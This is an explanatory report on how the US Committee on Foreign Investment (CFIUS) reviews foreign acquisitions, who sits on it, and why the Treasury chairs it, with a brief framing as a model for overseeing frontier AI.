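# How the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is composed and led, and what an overseer of frontier AI could take from it

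## What is CFIUS, and how does a case move through it?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a federal interagency body that examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and of some American land, for risks to national security. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and the heads of eight other departments and White House offices vote. Its design is relevant to AI because the dangers of the most capable models also fall within the fields of several departments, and no single department has the knowledge to judge them all.

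In its annual report to Congress on 2025, CFIUS describes its task as solely to determine a deal's effect on national security and to address any risk it finds. Two American companies can merge without CFIUS review. Congress defined the Committee's authority in Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, now part of Title 50 of the U.S. Code ("War and National Defense"). That authority mainly covers mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters affecting the company, "whether exercised or not", so a buyer can have it without owning a majority.

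The Committee can also examine smaller stakes in businesses that work on critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data about Americans. It can do so only if the stake gives the investor a seat or observer's place on the board, access to nonpublic technical information, or a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. The Committee can also review deals for land at ports and close to military bases and other sensitive government sites. This coverage has gaps. In 2022 the Treasury concluded that the Committee had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The Treasury has since added some bases to its list of sensitive sites.

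When a case runs its full course, the Committee clears the deal, clears it under a mitigation agreement, or refers it to the President, who alone may prohibit it or order the buyer to sell. A mitigation agreement sets binding conditions, which might keep certain facilities in the United States or restrict who can enter a computer system. While a case is open, the Committee may suspend a deal that has not yet closed.

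Before the Committee suspends a deal, attaches conditions or refers it to the President, it must analyse the risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* describes threat as the buyer's intentions and capabilities, vulnerability as any weak point in the American business, and consequence as what would follow if someone exploited that weak point.

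### How the Committee got its powers

President Ford created the Committee in 1975 by Executive Order 11858. Oil-exporting countries were buying large amounts of American securities, and the Committee was meant partly to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment, according to a Treasury memorandum. It met only ten times in its first five years. It could study a purchase but had no power to stop one, so officials found other ways to block deals. When a Japanese company bid for an American maker of specialty steel in 1983, the Department of Defense classified the metals, which were used in military aircraft, and the bidder withdrew.

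Four years later Fujitsu of Japan gave up its plan to buy Fairchild Semiconductor after government officials and the American chip industry opposed it. Abdelhady's *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* recounts that the deal's opponents still complained that the government had no legal authority to prevent such a purchase. Congress supplied that authority in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment, which became Section 721. The amendment's sponsors had wanted it to protect "essential commerce" as well as national security. The Reagan administration objected that this would turn a defense test into an economic one, and the President vetoed the first version of the trade bill containing the amendment, partly for that reason. Congress then dropped the phrase. The amendment did not mention the Committee. It gave the power to investigate to "the President or the President's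 designee", wording that still stood in the U.S. Code (2006). President Reagan then assigned the work to the Committee by executive order.

That left the Committee with wide discretion, and in 2006 Congress objected to how the Committee had used it. Dubai Ports World, a company controlled by a foreign government, was buying the commercial operations at six American ports. Many members of Congress believed that a 1992 amendment required a full investigation of any such buyer. The Committee's representatives answered that the amendment required one only if the purchase could affect national security, and that they had already concluded it could not. The company sold the port operations to an American owner, and Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which wrote the Committee itself into Section 721 and gave Congress more oversight of its decisions.

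Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in 2018 out of concern over Chinese investment in American technology. The law extended CFIUS's authority to some smaller stakes and land purchases, required companies to file certain deals, and lengthened the first stage of a case from 30 days to 45.

### From draft notice to decision

Suppose a French manufacturer agrees to buy an American maker of navigation instruments. The companies can start by sending the Treasury a draft of their notice, the full form of filing. If they stipulate that the deal falls within the Committee's jurisdiction, the Committee has ten business days to comment on the draft, and ten more to accept or comment on the formal notice. In 2025 the Committee took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and 3.44 to accept a formal notice. Once the Treasury's staff judge the notice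 complete, they send it to all the member agencies, and the review begins the next business day.

The review lasts up to 45 days. The Treasury runs the case with a co-lead agency, which it picks for its knowledge of the subject. The Director of National Intelligence must deliver an analysis of the threat within 30 days. According to CFIUS's guide to the process, companies have three business days to answer the Committee's questions unless the staff grant more time. The Committee can reject a notice if the companies don't answer in time, if the deal changes materially, or if information contradicts the filing. It rejected three notices in 2025.

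By the end of the review the Committee must either clear the navigation deal or open an investigation, which gives it up to 45 more days. An investigation follows if the deal threatens national security and nobody has yet found a way to reduce the risk. One also follows if a foreign government controls the buyer or if the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control, unless senior officials at the Treasury and the lead agency jointly determine that the deal will do no harm. The Committee also investigates if the lead agency recommends it and the Committee agrees. More than half of the notices from 2025 (114 of 207) went to investigation. In "extraordinary circumstances" the Treasury can extend an investigation once, by 15 days, at the lead agency's request, which happened eight times.

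If the Committee then refers the deal, the President has 15 days to announce a decision. The stages together have a statutory limit of 120 days for each notice, but companies may withdraw a notice and refile it with the Committee's approval, which restarts the count. The Committee can set terms in the meantime, including a refiling date and interim protections. Companies withdrew 61 notices from 2025, 58 of them after an investigation had begun, and refiled 51. In most instances the Committee had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the Committee's conditions. A hard case can therefore run well past 120 days without anyone missing a deadline.

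The agencies also use nearly all the time they have. The median notice that closed in review took 45 days, so even a deal that poses no problem may wait about six weeks. The median for notices that closed in investigation was 91 days, counting both stages. These figures exclude days on which a lapse in federal funding stopped the clock.

### The President's decision

To prohibit a deal, the President must find that credible evidence supports a belief that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". The President must also find that no other law, apart from the statute on economic emergencies, gives adequate authority to deal with the problem. The word "might" sets a low standard. Congress exempted both the findings and the President's action from judicial review.

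Presidents have prohibited only eleven transactions, nine of them since 2016. Two of those orders were not enforced, including President Biden's order against Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. President Trump had the Committee review that deal again and reversed the prohibition, and a national security agreement now gives the government some rights in U.S. Steel.

The power has more effect than this count suggests, because most companies that face a likely refusal withdraw first. In 2025 companies abandoned seven deals after the Committee could find no conditions that would resolve its concerns, or after they declined the ones it offered. The President issued two orders on that year's filings. Outsiders see little of the cases that don't reach the President, because Congress bars the Committee from publishing what companies file, and the Committee will neither confirm nor deny that a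 deal is before it. The President, by contrast, must announce a decision publicly.

### The short form

Companies with a simpler deal can instead submit a declaration, which generally should not exceed five pages. The Committee then has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the companies that it cannot reach a conclusion based on the declaration. The last response neither approves the deal nor objects to it, and leaves the companies to decide whether to file a full notice.

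The French buyer takes a small risk by filing a declaration. Of the 140 declarations from 2025, the Committee cleared 92, asked for a notice in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11; the companies withdrew the remaining one. If the Committee asks for a notice, the buyer has spent a month and still faces the 45-day review. Congress removed one source of delay by barring the Committee from asking companies to withdraw and refile a declaration, except to correct material errors or omissions.

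Filing is mandatory for some deals, including certain investments in businesses that make critical technologies and deals in which an investor backed by a foreign government takes a substantial interest in a sensitive business. The parties described 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 as mandatory. Parties to a mandatory filing may submit a full notice instead of a declaration. Other filings are voluntary, and many parties make them for the benefits of clearance.

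### Safe harbor

Once the Committee tells the companies in writing that it has finished with a deal, neither it nor the President will normally examine that deal again, a protection known as safe harbor. A deal that never went to the Committee stays open indefinitely to review and to an order to sell. FIRRMA requires the Committee to look for deals that nobody filed.

HieFo, a photonics company in California, took on that exposure when it bought Emcore's digital chips business in April 2024. On January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up the business, citing concerns over Chinese control of the company, according to Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026). His order in the Federal Register (2026) covers any interest in the assets that HieFo holds through partners, subsidiaries or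 affiliates. By then HieFo had owned the business for about twenty months, and unwinding a purchase that late is far worse for a buyer than waiting 45 days before closing it.

Until 2006, companies treated clearance as final. That year the French company Alcatel bought Lucent Technologies, which ran Bell Labs, and the Committee approved the deal on the condition that it could reopen the case if the companies "materially fail to comply" with their security agreement. Business groups objected that this removed the certainty that companies filed to get.

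Section 721 now allows the Committee to reopen a cleared deal on narrow grounds. It can do so if a party gave it false or misleading material information, or left material information out. It can also do so after a material breach of a mitigation agreement, but only if the monitoring agency certifies the breach and the Committee finds that no other remedy would work. Clearance protects only the deal the Committee reviewed. If the Committee cleared the French buyer's minority stake and the buyer later acquired rights that amounted to control, that change could count as a new transaction.

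### The caseload in 2025

The 207 notices and 140 declarations make 347 filings. Notices peaked at 286 in 2022 and have fallen each year since, while declarations rose from 116 in 2024. The Committee cleared 15 of the notices, about 7 percent, with a mitigation agreement or order. Investors from China accounted for the most notices, 33, but when the Committee counts each deal once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada rank higher, presumably because Chinese deals are more likely to go through the process more than once.

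The difference between filings and deals also affects the best-known figure on the Committee's speed. Excluding days of lapsed funding, the Committee cleared 67 percent of transactions in 2025 within the first period (30 days for a declaration, 45 for a notice). The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* specifies that the percentage counts distinct transactions, and one deal can produce a declaration and then two notices. The share of filings cleared in that period is nearer half. Ninety-two declarations cleared and at most 90 notices closed in review without a withdrawal, so the total is at most 182 of 347 filings, or 52 percent. The higher figure is the fairer guide to how a typical deal fares, while the lower one better reflects the agencies' workload.

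The Treasury is trying to shorten the process for investors it already knows. In 2025 it began piloting a Known Investor Program, which collects detailed information from foreign investors before they have a deal to file. It later asked for public comment in *Treasury Issues Request for Information on CFIUS Known Investor Program*. The fast track was not yet in force in September 2026, when *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that it was expected in 2027.

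## Who sits on the Committee, and what does each department bring?

The Committee's nine voting members are the heads of seven departments and two White House offices. Two other officials are non-voting members, and five more White House offices observe. The President or the Treasury can also add an agency for a particular deal. CFIUS lists the current participants on its website. Some hold their seats under Section 721 in the U.S. Code, and others under the White House's *Executive Order 11858*, as amended in 2008.

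| Role | Who | Source of the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | Treasury (chair), Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, State, Energy | Section 721 |
| Voting members | U.S. Trade Representative, Office of Science and Technology Policy | Executive Order 11858 |
| Members without a vote | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Labor | Section 721 |
| Observers | Office of Management and Budget, Council of Economic Advisers, National Security Council, National Economic Council, Homeland Security Council | Executive Order 11858 |
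| Members for particular deals | Agriculture, and others as needed | Section 721, the executive order and, for Agriculture, spending laws |

A President could remove the Trade Representative or the science office from the Committee by amending the executive order, but removing the Department of Energy would take an act of Congress. The observers can take part where appropriate and report to the President, so the President's staff can follow a case long before anyone refers it to the President.

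Each voting member agency must review every notice, whichever agency leads the case, according to *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A member may also make its own inquiries into a deal, but it must talk to the companies through the lead agency or with that agency present.

### The seven departments

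The Treasury brings financial expertise, which matters most when the buyer is a fund whose investors hold their stakes through several layers of companies. Someone has to work out who controls the fund before the Committee can tell whether it has jurisdiction. Officials told GAO that this had become harder, and that in certain countries they struggled to distinguish private control from state control. The Treasury has also begun to build its own technical expertise. In 2025 it set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists, to examine foreign investments.

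The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, knows which products its weapons depend on and how many companies can make them. That knowledge matters when a foreign investor wants to buy the only American maker of a component for military aircraft. The department also knows its own bases and has worried for years about foreign buyers acquiring property near sensitive sites. Section 721 requires the Committee to consult the Secretary of Defense on any rule that extends the Committee's land reviews into urban areas.

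The Department of Justice brings the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the main agency for countering foreign spies inside the United States. The FBI has no seat, but it told GAO that it joined nearly every meeting as part of Justice. In 2010 the FBI started a working group, later called Project Iceberg, to look for counterintelligence threats in deals that nobody had filed with the Committee. The group invited the intelligence agencies and the Committee's members to monthly meetings. Justice would matter in the sale of a company that holds medical or location records on millions of Americans, because a foreign intelligence service could search those records for people to recruit or blackmail.

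Section 721 defines national security to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the Department of Homeland Security has an interest in a broad range of the Committee's cases. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the owners of power grids, water systems and communications networks defend them against attack. The Coast Guard, also part of the department, is responsible for port security. The Committee would draw on this knowledge when reviewing a foreign purchase of a port terminal or of a company that writes control software for water plants.

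Commerce and State each run a system of export controls, and Section 721 uses both to define the "critical technologies" that bring smaller investments under the Committee's jurisdiction. Commerce's list covers civilian goods with military uses, such as some chipmaking equipment, and State's covers weapons and military services. The definition also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government decides to control under a law Congress passed together with FIRRMA.

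These two departments can also help the Committee decide whether another law already deals adequately with a risk, in which case the Committee need not act. Treasury officials told GAO that export controls are one example. If a foreign company buys an American maker of chip equipment, Commerce can explain whether the buyer would need a license to send the designs abroad. Commerce also compiles the government's data on foreign investment, and FIRRMA required it to report on Chinese investment every two years through 2026.

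State also contributes its knowledge of foreign governments. If a company owned by an allied government wanted to buy an American maker of missile parts, State could advise on the weapons rules and on how the ally would react to a refusal. It works with the Treasury to encourage allies to screen foreign investment themselves.

Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees 17 national laboratories, whose scientists work on subjects from reactor physics to supercomputing. Its expertise matters when a company that makes reactor parts is for sale, and federal controls on nuclear equipment and assistance are also part of the definition of critical technologies. In fiscal year 2016, Energy had only four staff dedicated to the Committee. One official told GAO that he took questions to specialists elsewhere in the department, who had other jobs. Consulting them can let a small team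 draw on the department's wider knowledge, provided the specialists can find the time.

The two White House offices have narrower roles, and neither co-led a case in 2016. The Office of the Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements, so it can judge whether a new rule would conflict with one. In 2025, it and the Treasury obtained commitments on investment security in trade agreements for the first time. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President on science, and its advice could be useful when a company's technology is too new to appear on any control list.

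### Which officials do the work

Cabinet secretaries can't read several hundred filings a year, so most of the work falls to their staff, who met weekly at the time of GAO's study. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) requires each member to designate an Assistant Secretary, or an equivalent official, to carry out whatever Committee duties the member delegates. That official must have been appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. Someone of that rank can usually speak for a department, which a career analyst can't do, and senators have had a chance to question them. FIRRMA also created a post at the Treasury, the Assistant Secretary for Investment Security, whose duties mainly concern the Committee.

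More consequential decisions require higher-ranking officials. When the Committee clears a notice, officials of the Treasury and the lead agency, each ranked Assistant Secretary or higher, must certify the result to Congress. Only a secretary or deputy secretary may request or grant the 15-day extension of an investigation. The same requirement applies to a decision to skip the investigation that normally follows when a foreign government controls the buyer. FIRRMA gave the Committee 90 days to write procedures for members to recuse themselves from cases in which they have a conflict of interest.

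### How Agriculture got a seat

Both Section 721 and the executive order allow the government to add members case by case, and the Treasury used to bring in the Department of Agriculture informally. Agriculture took part in roughly 25 of about 550 reviews from 2013 to 2016, and co-led three cases in 2016 without being a member. When GAO asked in 2018 whether Agriculture should have a permanent vote, the department said it was satisfied with the existing arrangement.

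The pressure for a formal seat came from Congress, where the Chinese company's land purchase in North Dakota had made some members more worried about foreign buyers of farmland. The spending law of March 9, 2024 made the Secretary of Agriculture a member for deals involving agricultural land, agricultural biotechnology or the agriculture industry, including transport, storage and processing. The chair decides which deals qualify, in coordination with the Secretary of Agriculture.

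On July 8, 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins signed a memorandum that recorded this arrangement and promised better sharing of information about foreign investment in farmland. The 2024 law had already required the seat, so the legal change was smaller than USDA's press release, *Secretary Rollins Continues Effort to Strengthen National Security by Defending Farm Security* (2025), suggests when it calls the memorandum "a huge step forward".

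Because the Committee works by consensus, Agriculture's seat means it must agree before the Committee can clear a deal that Agriculture reviews, as the law firm O'Melveny pointed out. But the 2024 law did not widen the Committee's jurisdiction, so a seat for Agriculture in 2022 would not have given the Committee jurisdiction over the North Dakota purchase.

One reason to limit Agriculture to agricultural deals is the workload of a full seat. On the figures for 2013 to 2016, about 95 percent of the reviews its staff would have had to work through had nothing to do with its field. But the limit also leaves Agriculture with less information. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2026) notes that a permanent member has full information on every deal, so it can decide for itself when it has a stake and should lead. Agriculture depends on the Treasury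 to recognize an agricultural question, which is easy when the target is a grain elevator but harder when it is a chemical company with one product that farmers can't replace.

Agriculture's seat also has a weak legal basis. Congress put it in a spending law and repeated it in a later one, without adding Agriculture to the list of members in Section 721. In 2025 the House passed the *Agricultural Risk Review Act of 2025*, which would add Agriculture to that list. The House included a similar provision in the farm bill it passed on April 30, 2026, and the Senate Agriculture Committee acted on its own version on September 16, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*, reported that leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released an agreed text on December 6, and that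 Congress had until December 11 to pass it. A separate House bill would go further and make Agriculture a permanent member for all deals.

### Health and Human Services asks to join

In a 2018 study, GAO examined whether other agencies should have votes too. It interviewed officials from the nine voting members, the two nonvoting members and three agencies outside the Committee, as well as 16 outside experts, including former officials and lawyers who represent companies before the Committee.

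The Department of Health and Human Services wanted to join because, its officials said, membership would help them identify and reduce security risks in their own fields more effectively. An official from one nonmember agency and a couple of the experts also thought new members could help by giving the Committee steadier access to knowledge of food security, biopharmaceuticals or telecommunications.

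Most agency officials GAO interviewed preferred the existing structure. Officials at most member agencies said that the Treasury generally identifies the cases that need outside knowledge and asks for it. Like Agriculture, the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, were content with their current roles. Officials from two nonmember agencies warned that having a vote on the Committee would greatly increase their workload, mostly with deals outside their expertise.

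This is weak evidence that the Committee had the right members. GAO found its experts by asking the people it interviewed to recommend others, and it cautioned that the answers could not be taken to represent the views of everyone involved. The officials who said that the Treasury catches the relevant cases were also poorly placed to know about the ones it missed.

Health and Human Services had a good case for a permanent seat. Section 721 counts certain dangerous pathogens and toxins as critical technologies, using a list drawn from that department's regulations and those of the Department of Agriculture. Congress thus relied on the two departments to identify dangerous biological materials but gave neither a permanent vote on who may buy the companies that handle them. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS still described Health and Human Services and the Department of Transportation as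 agencies it involves when a case calls for it.

### Why the intelligence director has no vote

GAO also asked about giving votes to the Committee's two nonvoting members. The Department of Labor did not want a vote. It had reviewed two of more than 300 cases since 2015 and saw no reason to do more. Section 721 does require the Committee's regulations to give the Secretary of Labor an appropriate role in mitigation agreements.

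The Director of National Intelligence does much more, because the director's office analyses the threat a buyer poses. The analysis must include the views of all the intelligence agencies concerned and identify gaps in what they know. For some cases, such as land deals or those involving a buyer the office has analysed in the past 12 months, the director may supply basic information instead. A few outside experts told GAO that giving the director a vote would sharpen the Committee's focus on national security.

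The director's own office opposed giving the director a vote, as did officials at a few other agencies. They valued the office's role as an impartial source of the threat analysis, and one official said that a vote could call that impartiality into question. If the director voted to block a purchase, other members would have reason to wonder whether the office had shaped its analysis to support the vote. A few of the outside experts added that voting could look like prescribing policy, which they did not consider a job for intelligence agencies.

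When Congress passed FIRRMA later that year, it kept the director as a nonvoting member. It also required the Committee to preserve the director's ability to produce "independent, objective" analysis consistent with the standards of the intelligence agencies.

This separation is only partial. The FBI belongs to the intelligence community and takes part through Justice, which votes. The director's analysis also covers only the threat from the buyer, while voting departments judge vulnerability and consequence. A member that wants to put conditions on a deal, or wants the President to block it, must propose or contribute to the risk analysis behind its recommendation.

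## Why does the Treasury chair the Committee, and what can the chair do?

The Treasury Secretary both runs the Committee and votes, unlike the Director of National Intelligence, who doesn't vote so that the threat analysis stays impartial. The Treasury leads what is now a security review because the Committee began as an economic body and acquired most of its security work later.

### How a finance ministry came to lead

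President Ford's 1975 order made a representative of the Treasury Secretary the chairman. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Committee's duties included analysing trends in foreign investment, advising on arrangements for foreign governments to consult Washington before making large investments, and considering whether new laws were needed. It could also review investments with major implications for the national interest. The Treasury suited both this work and the unstated aim of keeping Congress from restricting investment. One critic complained to Congress in 1979 that the Committee dealt only with the political side of foreign investment and never asked whether it was good for the economy.

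The Defense Department prompted most of the Committee's investigations between 1980 and 1987. In 1985 a Japanese company wanted to buy an American maker of specialized ball bearings for the military. It completed the purchase after agreeing to keep production in the United States. Two years later Defense objected to a French company's purchase of a computer division that did classified work. That sale went ahead after the American parent company took over the classified contracts. Both settlements resemble today's mitigation agreements.

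The Treasury, then under Secretary James Baker, opposed the Exon-Florio amendment, which gave the President power to block deals. After the amendment passed in 1988, a presidential memorandum reproduced in the U.S. Code assigned the new authority to the Treasury Secretary until an executive order could make permanent arrangements, and required the Secretary to consult the Committee.

Until 2007 the Treasury's chairmanship rested on presidential orders. Members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment after the Dubai Ports World dispute, and the one that became law made the Treasury Secretary the chair in Section 721. The House passed the final version by 370 votes to 45. Congress kept the Treasury as chair even though the law was an obvious chance to put a security department in charge.

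The present rules also preserve the 1975 aim of keeping investment open. Executive Order 11858 commits the government to support foreign investment "unequivocally", consistent with national security. In FIRRMA, Congress added that the Committee should not consider questions of national interest unrelated to national security. A department that deals only with threats would have little reason of its own to uphold either principle.

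The other reason Treasury chairs the Committee is that it brings financial expertise to questions of jurisdiction. Treasury officials told GAO in 2018 that the Committee typically finished its jurisdictional analysis in the first 10 to 12 days of a review. The Committee's conclusions on jurisdiction also affect companies that never file. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within the Committee's jurisdiction, and that it reviews 300 to 500 of them. Heifetz practises law before the Committee, and Grotto is a former National Security Council official now at Stanford. They say each analysis guides later ones inside the government, but the Committee doesn't publish them, so companies have to guess at the precedents.

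### What the chair controls

Some of the chair's powers come from Section 721, which only Congress can change, and others from an executive order that a President could rewrite.

| Power | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a notice, which starts the review | Section 721(b) | The notice must be complete |
| Name lead agencies for each case and for monitoring | Section 721(k) | For monitoring, the chair must consider whether the agency thinks it has the resources |
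| Call meetings | Section 721(k) | The President may also call them |
| Issue regulations | Executive Order 11858, section 4 | The chair must consult the Committee, and the public may comment |
| Act for the Committee and speak for it to Congress and the public | Executive Order 11858, section 4 | The chair must consult the Committee |
| Run the CFIUS Fund and transfer money to member agencies | Section 721(p), added by FIRRMA | Spending laws must allow it |
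| Centralize functions in the Treasury | Section 721(q), added by section 1724 of FIRRMA | The chair must consult the Committee |

The date on which the Treasury accepts a notice matters to a company that has promised to close a deal by a certain date. The statutory period runs from the chair's acceptance, as it already did in the U.S. Code (2014), and until then the Committee has no deadline. After consulting the other members, the chair can also ask the Director of National Intelligence to begin the threat analysis before the notice is accepted. This gives the analysts more time on a difficult buyer without lengthening the review.

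The White House order makes the chair's authority to act and speak for the Committee "exclusive" of the other department heads. Defense can oppose a deal inside the Committee, but it can't announce a decision to Congress on the Committee's behalf. The Treasury delivers any Committee recommendation that the President prohibit a deal. It also sends Congress the annual report and may assign studies to other members. FIRRMA required the chair, or someone the chair designated, to testify each year before two congressional committees on the Committee's resources and management. That requirement expired in August 2025, so Congress now has to request the testimony.

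Whoever issues the regulations decides much of what companies must do. A rule that took effect in December 2024, for example, changed the provisions on penalties, requests for information and the negotiation of mitigation agreements. But the Committee can also change companies' obligations without a rule. In May 2023 it posted an answer on its website about when an investment counts as complete. Mandatory filings are due 30 days before completion. Investors had taken completion to be the moment they gained rights such as a board seat, so they could buy a small passive stake at once and receive the seat after clearance. The answer moved completion to the moment they acquired any equity.

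Heifetz and Grotto argue that the law required the Committee to publish this change as a proposed rule and invite comments, and that the change made capital more expensive for the technology companies the Committee most wants to protect. They speak for the investors' side, having consulted dozens of lawyers who advise on such deals. Their example still shows a weakness in the chair's duty to hear objections, because that duty applies in full only when the government treats a change as a regulation.

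The chair's power under FIRRMA to centralize functions has had a more visible effect. Before 2018, several agencies searched separately for deals that the parties had not filed with the Committee. One agency examined 2,683 possible cases in 2016, and officials at several agencies told GAO that they couldn't spend as much time on this work as they wanted. Congress named this search as a function the chair could bring into the Treasury, and a Treasury office now leads it.

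### What the chair cannot do

Most of the order's checks on the chair are duties to consult, so the chair can hear from eight departments and offices and still ignore their advice. Other provisions make members harder to ignore. If any member tells the chair that a deal poses an unresolved threat to national security, the Committee must open an investigation. FIRRMA's provision on centralizing functions also preserves each department's authority to represent its own interests before the Committee.

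Section 721 also leaves intact the powers members hold under other laws. While a case is open, Defense may still, without the Treasury's permission, question a supplier under its own authority, and it could require in a purchasing contract that a production line stay in the United States. But the executive order bars Defense from offering to support clearance in exchange for that contract term. Defense also could not use the Committee's powers to enforce the term.

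The chair's power is weakest over staffing. Treasury officials told GAO in 2018 that the Committee had no central budget and that they could not decide how many people other agencies assigned to it. They had assessed their own department's staffing needs and encouraged the other agencies to do the same. GAO recommended that the Treasury coordinate these assessments, and the Treasury agreed. FIRRMA has since given the chair a fund to help member agencies with "emerging needs". The money adds to an agency's own budget, but the law gives the chair no say over whom the agency hires or what those people work on first.

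### The Office of Investment Security

The Treasury's Office of Investment Security (OIS) does the chair's daily work. Chris Pilkerton led it as Assistant Secretary in September 2026, when Fitzgerald reported on the planned fast track. CFIUS's *OIS Leadership Structure* describes six offices within it.

A notice of the French manufacturer's purchase would go to the Office of Reviews and Investigations. The Treasury Secretary or a designee appoints its head, the Staff Chairperson, under *31 C.F.R. § 800.205*. The office checks that filings are complete, tracks deadlines, coordinates the agencies and passes messages to the companies. It also represents the Treasury as a lead agency in every case, so a department that disagrees with the Treasury about a deal has to argue with the same people who manage the timetable.

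If the manufacturer never filed, the Office of Non-Notified Detection and Response might learn of the purchase. It can question the companies, ask them to file and investigate whether they broke a mandatory filing rule. If the Committee cleared the purchase with conditions, the Office of Compliance and Enforcement would help monitor those conditions. It represents the Treasury on every mitigation agreement and can take action against violations. In line with the open-investment policy, its duties also include keeping agreements from burdening companies more than the risk requires, and ending agreements that no longer serve a purpose.

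The Office of Policy and International Relations drafts regulations, deals with Congress and businesses, and helps allied governments set up their own investment screening. The Office of Global Transactions administers a program that restricts American investment in certain countries' artificial intelligence, quantum and semiconductor sectors.

The new Office of Research and Analysis gives technical help on inbound and outbound investment. It also runs the Investment Security Technology Initiative, which consults specialists in government, universities and industry about emerging technologies. Before the Treasury had this office, it relied more heavily on departments such as Defense and Energy to explain what a sensitive product could do. Having its own specialists should help the Treasury spot technical problems early and question other agencies' claims. It might also lead the Treasury to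 consult those agencies less. Because the cases are confidential, outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

### Setting priorities: the fast track

The Treasury's plan for a fast track shows how far a chair can steer the Committee, though the priority came from the President. On February 21, 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that reaffirmed openness to foreign investment. According to CFIUS's summary, it also directed the Committee to help investors from allied countries who could show their independence from foreign adversaries. In May, the Treasury responded by announcing the fast track, called the Known Investor Program.

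For the pilot it chose investors from different countries who were among the most frequent filers. They volunteered to complete a confidential questionnaire that required more information than an ordinary filing. The Treasury later proposed that participants should have filed at least three distinct deals in the previous three years, according to *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The French manufacturer, buying its first American company, would not qualify under that rule.

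Some of the lawyers whom Heifetz and Grotto consulted wanted a much wider program. One version would admit any investor the Committee had approved in the past two years, and treat its later deals as approved after 30 days unless the Committee decided otherwise. But Heifetz and Grotto acknowledge that risk depends on the target as well as the buyer. An investor who raises no concern when buying a fashion company may raise several when buying a cybersecurity company. Heifetz and Grotto suggest letting a senior official, such as a deputy secretary, set aside the 30-day default when the American business is sensitive.

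The Treasury has chosen a more cautious course. CFIUS states that the program will not change the Committee's jurisdiction or the process in Section 721, and the Treasury says in its Federal Register request for comments that faster handling must not weaken the security analysis. The chair can decide which investors to study in advance and what to ask them. But the other members still have to review each notice, so the fast track will save time only if departments such as Defense and Justice trust the information the Treasury has collected.

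### Should a security agency take over?

A few of the outside experts GAO interviewed for its 2018 study thought a national security agency in the chair might sharpen the Committee's focus or improve its monitoring and enforcement of mitigation agreements. Most officials from the voting agencies preferred to keep the Treasury as chair. A few said other agencies lacked its financial expertise and its mix of economic and security duties. A few agency officials and one outside expert said a change would require a lot of reorganization and have little effect on outcomes.

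That support was weaker than it sounds. Officials from four member agencies did not answer the question, so the majority may have been about five of the nine voting agencies, probably including the Treasury. The officials who did answer also had to keep working with the chair they were assessing.

Some history supports the critics. The Treasury resisted the law that gave the Committee its power, and in the 1980s Defense raised most of the cases. Today, a chair that cared mainly about investment could do harm by putting little effort into finding unfiled deals or by choosing a lead agency unlikely to press hard, even if it never cleared a dangerous deal over another member's objection.

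The record since then fits less well with the idea that the Treasury makes the Committee lenient. The Treasury has held the chair since 1975, but Presidents prohibited two deals before 2016 and nine from that year on, so something other than the chair must explain most of the increase. Congress became more worried about China and widened the Committee's powers, and different Presidents took different views of foreign investment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Committee operates under the President's authority and reflects the President's policies. The same would be true of a committee led by Defense or Homeland Security.

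A new chair alone would also do little for enforcement. Several member agencies told GAO that they had fewer people monitoring mitigation agreements than they wanted. If Homeland Security had been the chair, it would have faced the same shortage and had no more authority than the Treasury had to make other departments hire.

The Treasury also runs a program in which it doesn't have to persuade eight other voting members, and it has not been lenient there. In October 2026 it proposed new limits on American investment abroad in the *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that had mostly taken a lighter approach to technology controls. Congress had already passed the law behind these rules, so the Treasury did not act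 purely by choice. Even so, the proposal is evidence that a finance ministry will restrict investment when the law and the President call for it.

The Treasury's financial expertise justifies giving it a part in every case, but it doesn't settle who should chair the Committee, even though it is often cited as a reason for the Treasury to do so. The Treasury relies on Defense for knowledge of weapons without Defense holding the chair, and a security agency in the chair could rely on the Treasury for knowledge of ownership structures in the same way.

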